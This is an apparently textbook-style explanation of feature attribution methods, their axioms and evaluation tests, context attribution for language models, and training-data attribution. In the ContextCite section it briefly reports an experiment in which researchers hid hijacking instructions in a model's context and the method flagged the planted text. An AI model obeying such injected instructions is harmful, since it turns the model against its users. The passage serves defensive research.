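A medical risk score might rise with each of two symptoms, x₁ and x₂, but never exceed 1. A network can compute this score with a single unit, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 at the input (1, 0.5) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The methods have to assign a share of that 1 to each symptom.

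### Methods that use gradients

The gradient ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when x_i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. It is the counterpart of a weight in a linear model, and standard software computes it for all features in one backward pass through the network. An early method described by Wang and colleagues draws a heatmap of the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour values. Another simple method, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature.

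At (1, 0.5) both methods assign 0 to each symptom. The symptoms add up to 1.5, well above the ceiling, so a slight change in either has no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature version of this function to show why gradients can mislead, since the only feature gets no credit even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. Networks contain many units that level off in this way, a problem known as saturation.

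Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks change how the backward pass treats negative values, which gives sharper pictures. However, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues showing that both methods largely reconstruct the input image, regardless of the network's output.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids saturation by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

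a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the line runs through the points (α, 0.5α), where the symptoms add up to 1.5α. The gradient for each feature is 1 until α reaches 2/3, where the sum hits the ceiling, and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 2/3 for both features. Multiplying it by the distance each feature travels, 1 and 0.5, gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. For a real network, software approximates the integral by computing gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line.

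Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [z_i w_ij / Σ_k z_k w_kj] · R_j

z_i is the output of unit i and w_ij is the weight from i to j. Common variants add a small number to the denominator for stability or treat positive and negative contributions differently. Deng and colleagues report that the stabilised version is equivalent to gradient × input when the network uses ReLU. In the example, the stabilised version gives 0 and 0 because the constant 1 in the unit's formula receives all the relevance. The related method DeepLIFT compares each unit's output with its output at the baseline. In the example, the unit's input changes by 1.5 and its output by 1, a slope of 2/3,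 so DeepLIFT's basic rule gives 2/3 and 1/3, as integrated gradients does.

Grad-CAM is a popular method for image networks. It stops at the last convolutional layer, which represents the picture as K small grids of numbers, A₁ to A_K. The importance of grid k is its average gradient, and the heatmap is a weighted sum with the negative values removed:

ω_k = average over grid positions of ∂f_c/∂A_k

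heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k ω_k A_k)

Here f_c is the score for one category, such as "sparrow". The grid then has to be enlarged to the size of the photograph, which relies on the same assumption as ProtoPNet's boxes about what each cell covers.

### Methods that remove features

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records how far the output falls, so it needs no gradients. Removing x₁ from the example lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, and removing x₂ leaves it at 1, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. For images, researchers usually cover a whole patch because a single pixel rarely matters.

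The order in which features disappear can make a difference. If x₁ has already gone, removing x₂ lowers the output by 0.5. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, take an average over all such situations:

a_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With two features there are only two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, each adds 0.5. The averages are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

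With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets of features, so calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical. Sundararajan and colleagues note that even going through the pixels of a 100-by-100 picture in one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values with less computation.

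LIME takes a different approach. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The weights of this surrogate become the scores. In the notation of Deng and colleagues, slightly simplified, LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ over copies x̃ of π(x̃) · (f(x̃) − w · x̃)² + λ|w|

The factor π(x̃) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and λ penalises surrogates that use many features. In the example, suppose the copies are the four combinations of present and absent symptoms, and each missing symptom halves a copy's weight. If there is no penalty and the surrogate may include a constant, the best fit gives scores of 2/3 and 1/6. If all four copies counted equally, the scores would instead be 0.75 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values.

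### Which question does each answer fit?

None of these results comes from a mistake in the calculation, since each method measures something different.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question that the scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a slight change in this feature change the output? |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 | How far would the output fall if only this feature were missing? |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | How much does this feature add on average if features arrive in random order? |
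| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much of the rise comes from this feature if both grow steadily from the baseline? |
| LIME, weighted as above | 2/3 | 1/6 | How much weight does this feature have in a linear imitation of the model near this input? |

A patient who wants to know whether getting rid of the second symptom alone would lower the score needs occlusion, which correctly shows that it would not. The Shapley value of 0.25 would wrongly suggest that it would. An insurer that bases a premium on the score and has to itemise the bill needs shares that add up to the total. Shapley values and integrated gradients both provide such shares, but they would divide the premium differently.

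The attributions also depend on the baseline. If it moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 and 0, because the new baseline is a patient with only the first symptom, whose score is already 1, which leaves no difference to explain. Occlusion and Shapley values would also be 0 and 0. A poorly chosen baseline can therefore hide important features. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives no credit to the feathers of a black bird, even if the network relies on them heavily.

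Some methods replace missing features with values from other data instead of a fixed baseline. Lu distinguishes three ways to do this. One draws replacements at random from the data, which can produce combinations of values that never occur. Another draws values that fit the features still present. The third draws values using a causal model of the data, which people seldom have.

Even a replacement word that fits the sentence can distort a word's score. Lu examines a sentiment classifier that labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Researchers' rankings, checked against the model's behaviour, place "plot" second in importance, after "confusing". To measure the contribution of "plot", a method may compare "plot is fun but brief" with "practice is fun but brief". The classifier gives the negative label a probability of 3% for the first sentence and 51% for the second.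 "Plot" appears to count strongly against the negative label only because "practice" has an influence of its own.

### The axioms

Since nobody knows the correct scores for a deep network, researchers have proposed axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss five that have become standard:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy it. In the example, the gradient scores add up to 0, those from occlusion to 0.5 and those from LIME to 5/6, when the total should be 1.
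- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. A feature that never affects the output must get zero. Gradients fail the first part because of saturation.
- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however they compute it. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it, as do Shapley values and occlusion, which use only the outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.
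- Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values satisfy it, but the penalty in LIME can break it.
- Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. Of the methods in the table, only LIME can fail this, because it samples its copies at random.

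Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT can violate implementation invariance. Their scores depend on the units between input and output, so the scores can differ for two networks that compute the same function. The version of LRP that matches gradient × input should avoid this if both networks use ReLU, but it then has the same problem with saturation as the gradient.

Integrated gradients is a path method, meaning it adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Friedman that only path methods satisfy four axioms: completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. They then prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

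However, this result covers only methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over many paths, each of which switches the features on one at a time, and they also satisfy all five axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value and so determines the output. Shapley values give each feature half, because the output stays at zero until both are switched on. They admit that the choice between these answers seems somewhat subjective. They prefer integrated gradients partly because it needs less computation, and partly because Shapley values require running the model on odd mixtures of input and baseline that it never saw in training.

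Wang and colleagues caution that an attribution can satisfy such axioms and still be useless. This seems right, because the axioms restrict how the scores relate to one another and to the function but don't ensure that the features or the baseline suit the person asking for the explanation.

### A few common forms

Deng and colleagues sort attribution methods into seven families according to their original formulas, then show that many are versions of the same few calculations.

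Feature removal covers 26 methods, including occlusion, Shapley values and LIME. They differ in what they put in place of a missing feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure, and how they combine the results from different sets of features. Other methods multiply the difference between the input and a baseline by some kind of gradient. Gradient × input uses the ordinary gradient, integrated gradients uses an average gradient, and LRP and DeepLIFT replace the derivative of each unit with a ratio.

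A third form connects these two groups. It separates the effects of single features from the interactions among them:

f(x) = f(x′) + Σ_j φ(j) + Σ_S I(S)

Here φ(j) is the effect of feature j alone, and I(S) is the interaction among the features in a set S of two or more. An attribution gives each feature some share of all these effects. Deng and colleagues report that 14 methods fit this description and differ only in how they set the shares.

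In the risk-score example, x₁ alone raises the output by 1 and x₂ alone raises it by 0.5. Together they raise it by only 1, so the interaction is −0.5, the amount lost to the ceiling. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients differ here only in how much of this loss they subtract from each feature's individual effect. Occlusion subtracts the full loss from both features, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Shapley values split the loss evenly, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the features' values, subtracting 1/3 from x₁ and 1/6 from x₂, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

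Deng and colleagues use this form to set three conditions. An attribution must account for every effect, divide each effect only among the features involved in it, and count each effect exactly once. Only six of the 14 methods meet all three conditions: Shapley values, integrated gradients, its variant expected gradients, two versions of DeepLIFT, and Deep SHAP. Occlusion fails because it counts interactions more than once, as it did with the ceiling.

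They also suggest that a method is more likely to be sound if it fits more of the common forms. Shapley values fit five of the seven forms they list, and integrated gradients fits four. The number of forms is weak evidence, because the forms overlap and a method can fit many of them without answering the user's question. A method that fails the three conditions can still be the right choice, as occlusion was for the patient who wanted to know about removing one symptom.

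### Attribution to the prompt of a language model

For a language model, the features can be the tokens of the prompt or longer pieces such as sentences and documents. Longer pieces are often more useful because assistants now answer many questions from retrieved articles, and readers want to know which passage an answer came from. The explained output is usually the probability that the model would write the same response again.

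*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem context attribution. Context attribution looks for the passages that caused the model to write a statement, whereas ordinary citation points to passages that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the attribution should identify that sentence even though no passage supports the claim. If the model relied on knowledge from its training, the attribution should point to no passage.

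The ContextCite method is close to LIME. It divides the context into d sources, normally sentences, and repeatedly deletes a random selection of them. For each shortened context, it computes the probability f(v) of the original response R to the query Q:

f(v) = p(R | the sources that v keeps, Q)

The vector v has a 1 for each source kept and a 0 for each source deleted. The method converts each probability f(v) to log-odds, log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))]. It then fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds using LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and uses the remaining weights as the sources' scores.

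Fitting the surrogate takes fewer runs when the response depends on only a few sources. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which cover questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They used two language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and two measures of accuracy. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they deleted new random sets of sources, added up the scores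 of the sources that remained after each deletion, and checked how closely the ranking of these totals matched the ranking of the response's actual probabilities. A perfect match gives an LDS of 1. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two measures as existing ways of evaluating such methods.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives (leave-one-out deletion, attention weights, gradients, and similarity of meaning between source and response). More runs could improve its scores. Attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. LDS somewhat favours ContextCite, since the method learns from random deletions and LDS tests it on more of them. This is less of a concern for the top-k drop.

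Random deletion can beat leave-one-out partly because sources can be redundant. Suppose two articles both contain the answer, and either alone is enough. Deleting one leaves the response unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Random deletion sometimes removes both, which shows that the response depends on them. A linear fit to the probabilities would give each article a score of about 0.5.

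The scores also had practical uses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that were meant to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Answers also improved when the model answered again using only the most relevant sources.

The main drawback is that every new response needs its own set of runs. *SelfCite* (2025), which uses ContextCite to obtain citations, puts the typical number at 32 to 256. Later methods try to reduce this number. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use the results of earlier runs to choose which sources to keep next, concentrating on the promising ones. They report up to 30% fewer runs with equal or better attributions on several question-answering datasets.

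Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, save more by learning from deletions once and reusing the result. Attention heads differ in what they do. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a player's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the text, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. The method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head h in each layer ℓ:

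score of source i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · (attention from head h in layer ℓ to source i)

Training AT2 takes several deletions for each example in a training set. It can then score a new response from attention weights the model has already computed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it about as accurate as methods that run new deletions for every response, and several times more efficient. They also used it to find which of the intermediate "thoughts" that some models write before answering influenced the final response.

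None of these methods guarantees the accuracy of an individual score. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for leave-one-out effects if the model is "stable". The method treats deletion as a gradual weakening of a token, and combines exact gradients with random samples of higher-order derivatives. For such a model, the number of calls needed to estimate all the effects with an error of about ε grows as √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is. For an error of 0.01, this means about 215 calls times an unknown constant. Each call takes longer than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better.

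Stability means, roughly, that the higher-order terms in the model's response to weakened tokens shrink very quickly. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, but one small model is weak evidence for the much larger ones that people use. Stability also depends on how tokens are weakened, and researchers have not agreed on a method. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out effects would give zero to both of the articles that contain the same answer.

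### What attributions require, and what would show one wrong

A feature attribution is usually a local explanation, which explains one output relative to a baseline. In the risk-score example, a reader could not infer the ceiling from any single patient's pair of scores.

Feature-level methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME need only the ability to run the model on altered inputs, so an outsider can use them on a commercial system. For language models, ContextCite and the method of Pan and colleagues also need the probabilities of the tokens in the response, which some services provide. Gradient methods, LRP and Grad-CAM need the network itself, and AT2 needs its attention weights.

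As with neural additive models, the features have to mean something to the reader, and single pixels rarely do. Mumuni and Mumuni add that pixel values can vary without visibly changing the picture. People therefore look at regions of a heatmap and interpret them themselves. A bright patch on a bird's wing does not show whether colour, shape or texture affected the prediction. Sentences in a prompt are much easier to interpret because a reader can check what each one says.

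The baseline must represent the absence of features in a way that makes sense for the question, and one number per feature must be a useful summary. A single number is not a useful summary when interactions between features dominate. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two switches is on and 0 otherwise. With both switches on and a baseline of both off, each switch has a Shapley value of 0, because it adds 1 if turned on first and subtracts 1 if turned on second, and the Shapley value averages the two. Yet turning off either switch would change the output from 0 to 1.

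Some errors are easy to detect. If a method is supposed to satisfy completeness, a user can add up the scores and compare the total with the difference in output. If it is supposed to satisfy sensitivity, a non-zero score for a feature that never affects the output is an error. For a surrogate such as LIME or ContextCite, the user can delete a new selection of features and compare the surrogate's prediction with the model's actual output. Large differences would mean that the scores do not describe the model's behaviour on this input.

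Deletion tests are harder to interpret for other methods. In the risk score, 0.25 is the correct Shapley value for x₂ even though removing x₂ has no effect, because a Shapley value isn't meant to predict the effect of that removal. Deleting a feature can also make the input so unnatural that the model's output changes for that reason rather than because the feature is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find a test that separated this effect from errors in the model or the attribution.

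## How far can feature attributions be trusted?

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a deep network's output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by deleting features, randomizing the model, comparing methods with one another, or building tasks where they know which features matter. Popular methods have done badly on many of these tests, but several of the tests have serious faults.

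### Deleting features and retraining

The simplest test of a feature attribution is to delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall steeply. But with photographs, accuracy can also fall steeply because the deletions make the images look unnatural.

Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so missing information explains only a small part of the drop.

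Hooker and colleagues' alternative is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It uses the attribution method being tested to score every pixel in every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks on the modified images. The worse the new networks do, the better the attribution, because it identified the information they needed. Random rankings and rankings from an edge detector, neither of which uses the model, serve as baselines.

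On three photo datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking, and usually worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants of it did far better than the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data in which only four of the 16 features carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking therefore put the other 12 first. Deleting features in that order without retraining quickly ruined the model's accuracy, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

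The artificial data also reveal a weakness in retraining. All 16 features share one noise signal, and a least-squares model gives the 12 useless ones some weight to cancel it, so the original model does depend on them. ROAR measures how much the remaining data reveal about the label, not what the original model depends on. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR measures the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. An auditor who wants to know what a finished model relies on needs to test that model rather than a retrained one.

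Another problem with retraining, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes, is that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If an attribution picks out a bird exactly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped grey patch, and the outline may be enough to identify the species.

Blurry maps also seem to score better on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) improved its own method's ROAR result just by smoothing the scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version revised for a 2026 workshop, reports that this bias is persistent in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove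 whole objects, which may explain some of their success. The evidence that the basic methods are no better than chance is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2018.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more modest requirement. If an attribution explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network forgets it. (A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture.)

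One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. Another shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, and it does no better than chance on new images.

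Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights were random, in every network and dataset Adebayo and colleagues used. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as important. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which fits the earlier theoretical finding that the method largely reconstructs the input.

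The bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which preserves the image's shape. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily mistake one from a network with untrained layers for a real explanation.

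Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may respond to it because nothing else is there. A trained network should respond to the digit too, so similar maps would then be correct for both networks.

They built tasks in which attributions for trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. For a trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso. For an untrained network, they highlighted both photographs equally. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the test when the task is one where the attributions should differ.

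Tasks like these come closest to providing a right answer for checking attributions, but only if the network solved the task as the designers intended. The network for paired photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so it had not learned the rule perfectly. A method that works on artificial pairs may also fail on ordinary photographs.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that two kinds of test rank attribution methods differently. In the first, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. In the second test, which randomizes the network's weights, the order was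 roughly the reverse.

One cause is the way researchers compare maps. The usual similarity measure, SSIM, multiplies two factors for each patch of the maps A and B, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity almost vanishes. A method that returned random scores would therefore pass with top marks, and gradients in deep networks do look rather like noise.

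The other cause is that scrambling the upper layers does not change everything. The lower layers still do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, so a faithful map should still assign it no importance. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 category scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. If a network still behaves much as before, a good explanation of it should not change much either.

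Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check but not as a way of ranking methods, which seems right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still runs the check on a newer kind of image model, and finds that the model's maps change greatly once all the layers are random. This rules out the possibility that the method is just an elaborate edge detector, but it doesn't show that the original maps were right.

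### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of them, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. When comparing methods, they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. They rarely compared the scores themselves, which are on different scales.

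Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two attribution methods agree. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two methods have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both lists. Suppose one method lists income, age and debts as the top three, and another lists debts, age and savings. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is 1/3, because only age is in the same position.

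One study compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. On a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced partly opposite rankings for some defendants. The methods seemed to agree more on which features were most important, but this was measured on the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three.

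On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on feature size. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001, about what two random rankings would give.

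Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting attributions to about two dozen practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

One response is to reduce the disagreement during training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to the training objective, so developers can choose how much agreement they want. This might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But two methods can both be misleading even when they agree, so agreement alone is weak evidence that either is right.

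More recent work has found that feature rankings can conflict even when they all come from a single perfect method. Suppose a bank's records contain two almost identical measures of income. One model may rely on the first measure and an equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when retraining replaces one with the other, while a fixed ranking must be wrong about one of them. Declaring the two measures tied would leave the features only partly ranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can avoid this choice when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that such competing models exist, and a proof-checking program has verified it. The bank could get a stable ranking by combining the rankings from many models, but the result would no longer describe the single model that decides on loans.

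### Why some scores cannot answer some questions

People often use attributions to predict the effect of a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such conclusions can be no more reliable than guessing.

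The idea is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a loan score depends only on an applicant's savings z. The baseline is z = 0, the applicant has z = 1, and three banks use different models:

- Model A gives a score of z.
- Model B rises by 3 per unit of savings until z = 0.5, then falls by 1 per unit.
- Model C gives 2z but never more than 1.

| Model | Score at z = 0 | Score at z = 1 | Attribution to savings | Score at z = 1.1 |
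|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness requires it to receive the whole difference of 1 between the applicant's output and the baseline's. The attribution is therefore 1 at all three banks, even though saving a little more would help the applicant at bank A, hurt at bank B and make no difference at bank C. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution which bank they are dealing with.

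Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features through linearity. They define linearity to mean that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. One feature's function can therefore be a curve like B, and the other features won't affect that feature's score. If the baseline is a set of examples instead of a single point, the feature's score is its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. Away from the input, the curve can be a straight line, and changing the line's slope changes the average, so the score can take any chosen value. For any score and any behaviour near the input, there is therefore a model that has both.

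Now suppose someone uses the score to decide between two claims, for instance that more savings would raise the output or lower it. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct verdict when the first claim is true, and p₁ the chance when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is already the maximum.

The theorem has four conditions:

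- The method must be complete and linear, as integrated gradients and the most common form of SHAP are.
- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input.
- The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The possible models must include ones that bend as B does. Networks built from ReLU units can do this, but linear models cannot, and for linear models these attributions are correct.

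p₀ and p₁ refer to the worst possible model, and real training may seldom produce anything like B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection with a very simple family of curves, for which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time on average.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, training ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case.

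Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because they describe how the model behaves close to the input. The gradient is always a reliable guide for a small enough change. Every method was close to guessing on images, but this is perhaps less damaging because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read heatmaps by region.

### How strong are the replies?

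The most common defence is that methods disagree because they measure different things, as in the risk-score example. The results of Krishna and colleagues partly support this. On tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Since the two pairs measure different things, their disagreement doesn't indicate an error. But this defends the formulas more than their use, because most practitioners in the study had no principled way to choose between them.

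A better defence is to first state the question the attribution should answer and then check the attribution against it, as ContextCite does with its deletion tests. Yona and Greenfeld also recommend comparing methods on particular tasks instead of approving or rejecting them in general.

Once the question is clear, it may be possible to answer it without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can find out whether a model responds to a feature by running it on random variations of that feature. Suppose the model's output never changes faster than its input, and an auditor wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, n runs find such a change with a probability of at least

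1 − (1 − 2 · 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five runs are enough for 92%, and the test never gives a false positive. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test cannot replace attribution for a whole photograph.

Hooker and colleagues argue that a baseline value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Another proposal is therefore to blank out random features throughout training, so that the model learns to treat a grey patch, for example, as missing information. The jump from 0.5% to 63.53% accuracy on damaged photographs suggests that this would remove much of the distortion in deletion tests. However, it requires control over training, as built-in interpretability does, and the theorem still applies. All three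 loan models already treat zero savings the same way, and the attribution still cannot be used to distinguish them.

### What an attribution can support today

A complete attribution method is good enough to itemise the insurer's premium, and a gradient is good enough to predict the effect of a very small change. A surrogate such as LIME can predict the effect of deleting features once it has passed a test on deletions it was not fitted to.

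For most other purposes, an attribution is a source of hypotheses. Suppose a heatmap for an X-ray model highlights a hospital's watermark. An auditor can cover the watermark on a few hundred scans, add it to others, and see whether the diagnoses change. If they do, the auditor has evidence that the model uses the watermark, and that evidence doesn't depend on the heatmap. If the heatmap doesn't highlight the watermark, the model may still use it, so an auditor who cares about watermarks should run the same test anyway.

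A positive score also doesn't mean that a loan applicant should increase that feature, since the model might behave like B. Claims about the world need even more evidence, especially when features are strongly correlated.

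## How do instance-based methods trace a prediction to training examples?

An auditor who has shown that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's watermark may then want to know which training scans caused this. Feature attributions cannot identify those scans because they treat the trained model as fixed. Instance-based methods return training examples that resemble the new input or, in training-data attribution, examples that appear to have changed the model's output.

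### Resemblance and influence

Software can look for training examples that resemble a new input by comparing the features a late layer of the network computes for each. The training examples whose features are closest to the input's are its nearest neighbours. The network needs to run only once on each training example, and the features can be stored and reused. ProtoPNet compares parts of images in a similar way, but it uses the comparison to make its prediction, whereas a neighbour search happens after the prediction.

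The neighbours are examples the network represents similarly to the input, but they may have had no effect on its training. The same search works on photographs outside the training set, and one of those may be closer to the input than any training image.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows that a training example's resemblance to a test example can be a poor guide to its influence on the prediction. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined its prediction for one test image of a 7. Many of the 7s in the training set were harmful, meaning that removing one would have improved the prediction, but a score based on pixel similarity made all of them look helpful. Pixel similarity ignores how badly the model fits a training example, which affects how strongly the example influences the weights.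 It also ignores whether the other examples counteract that influence.

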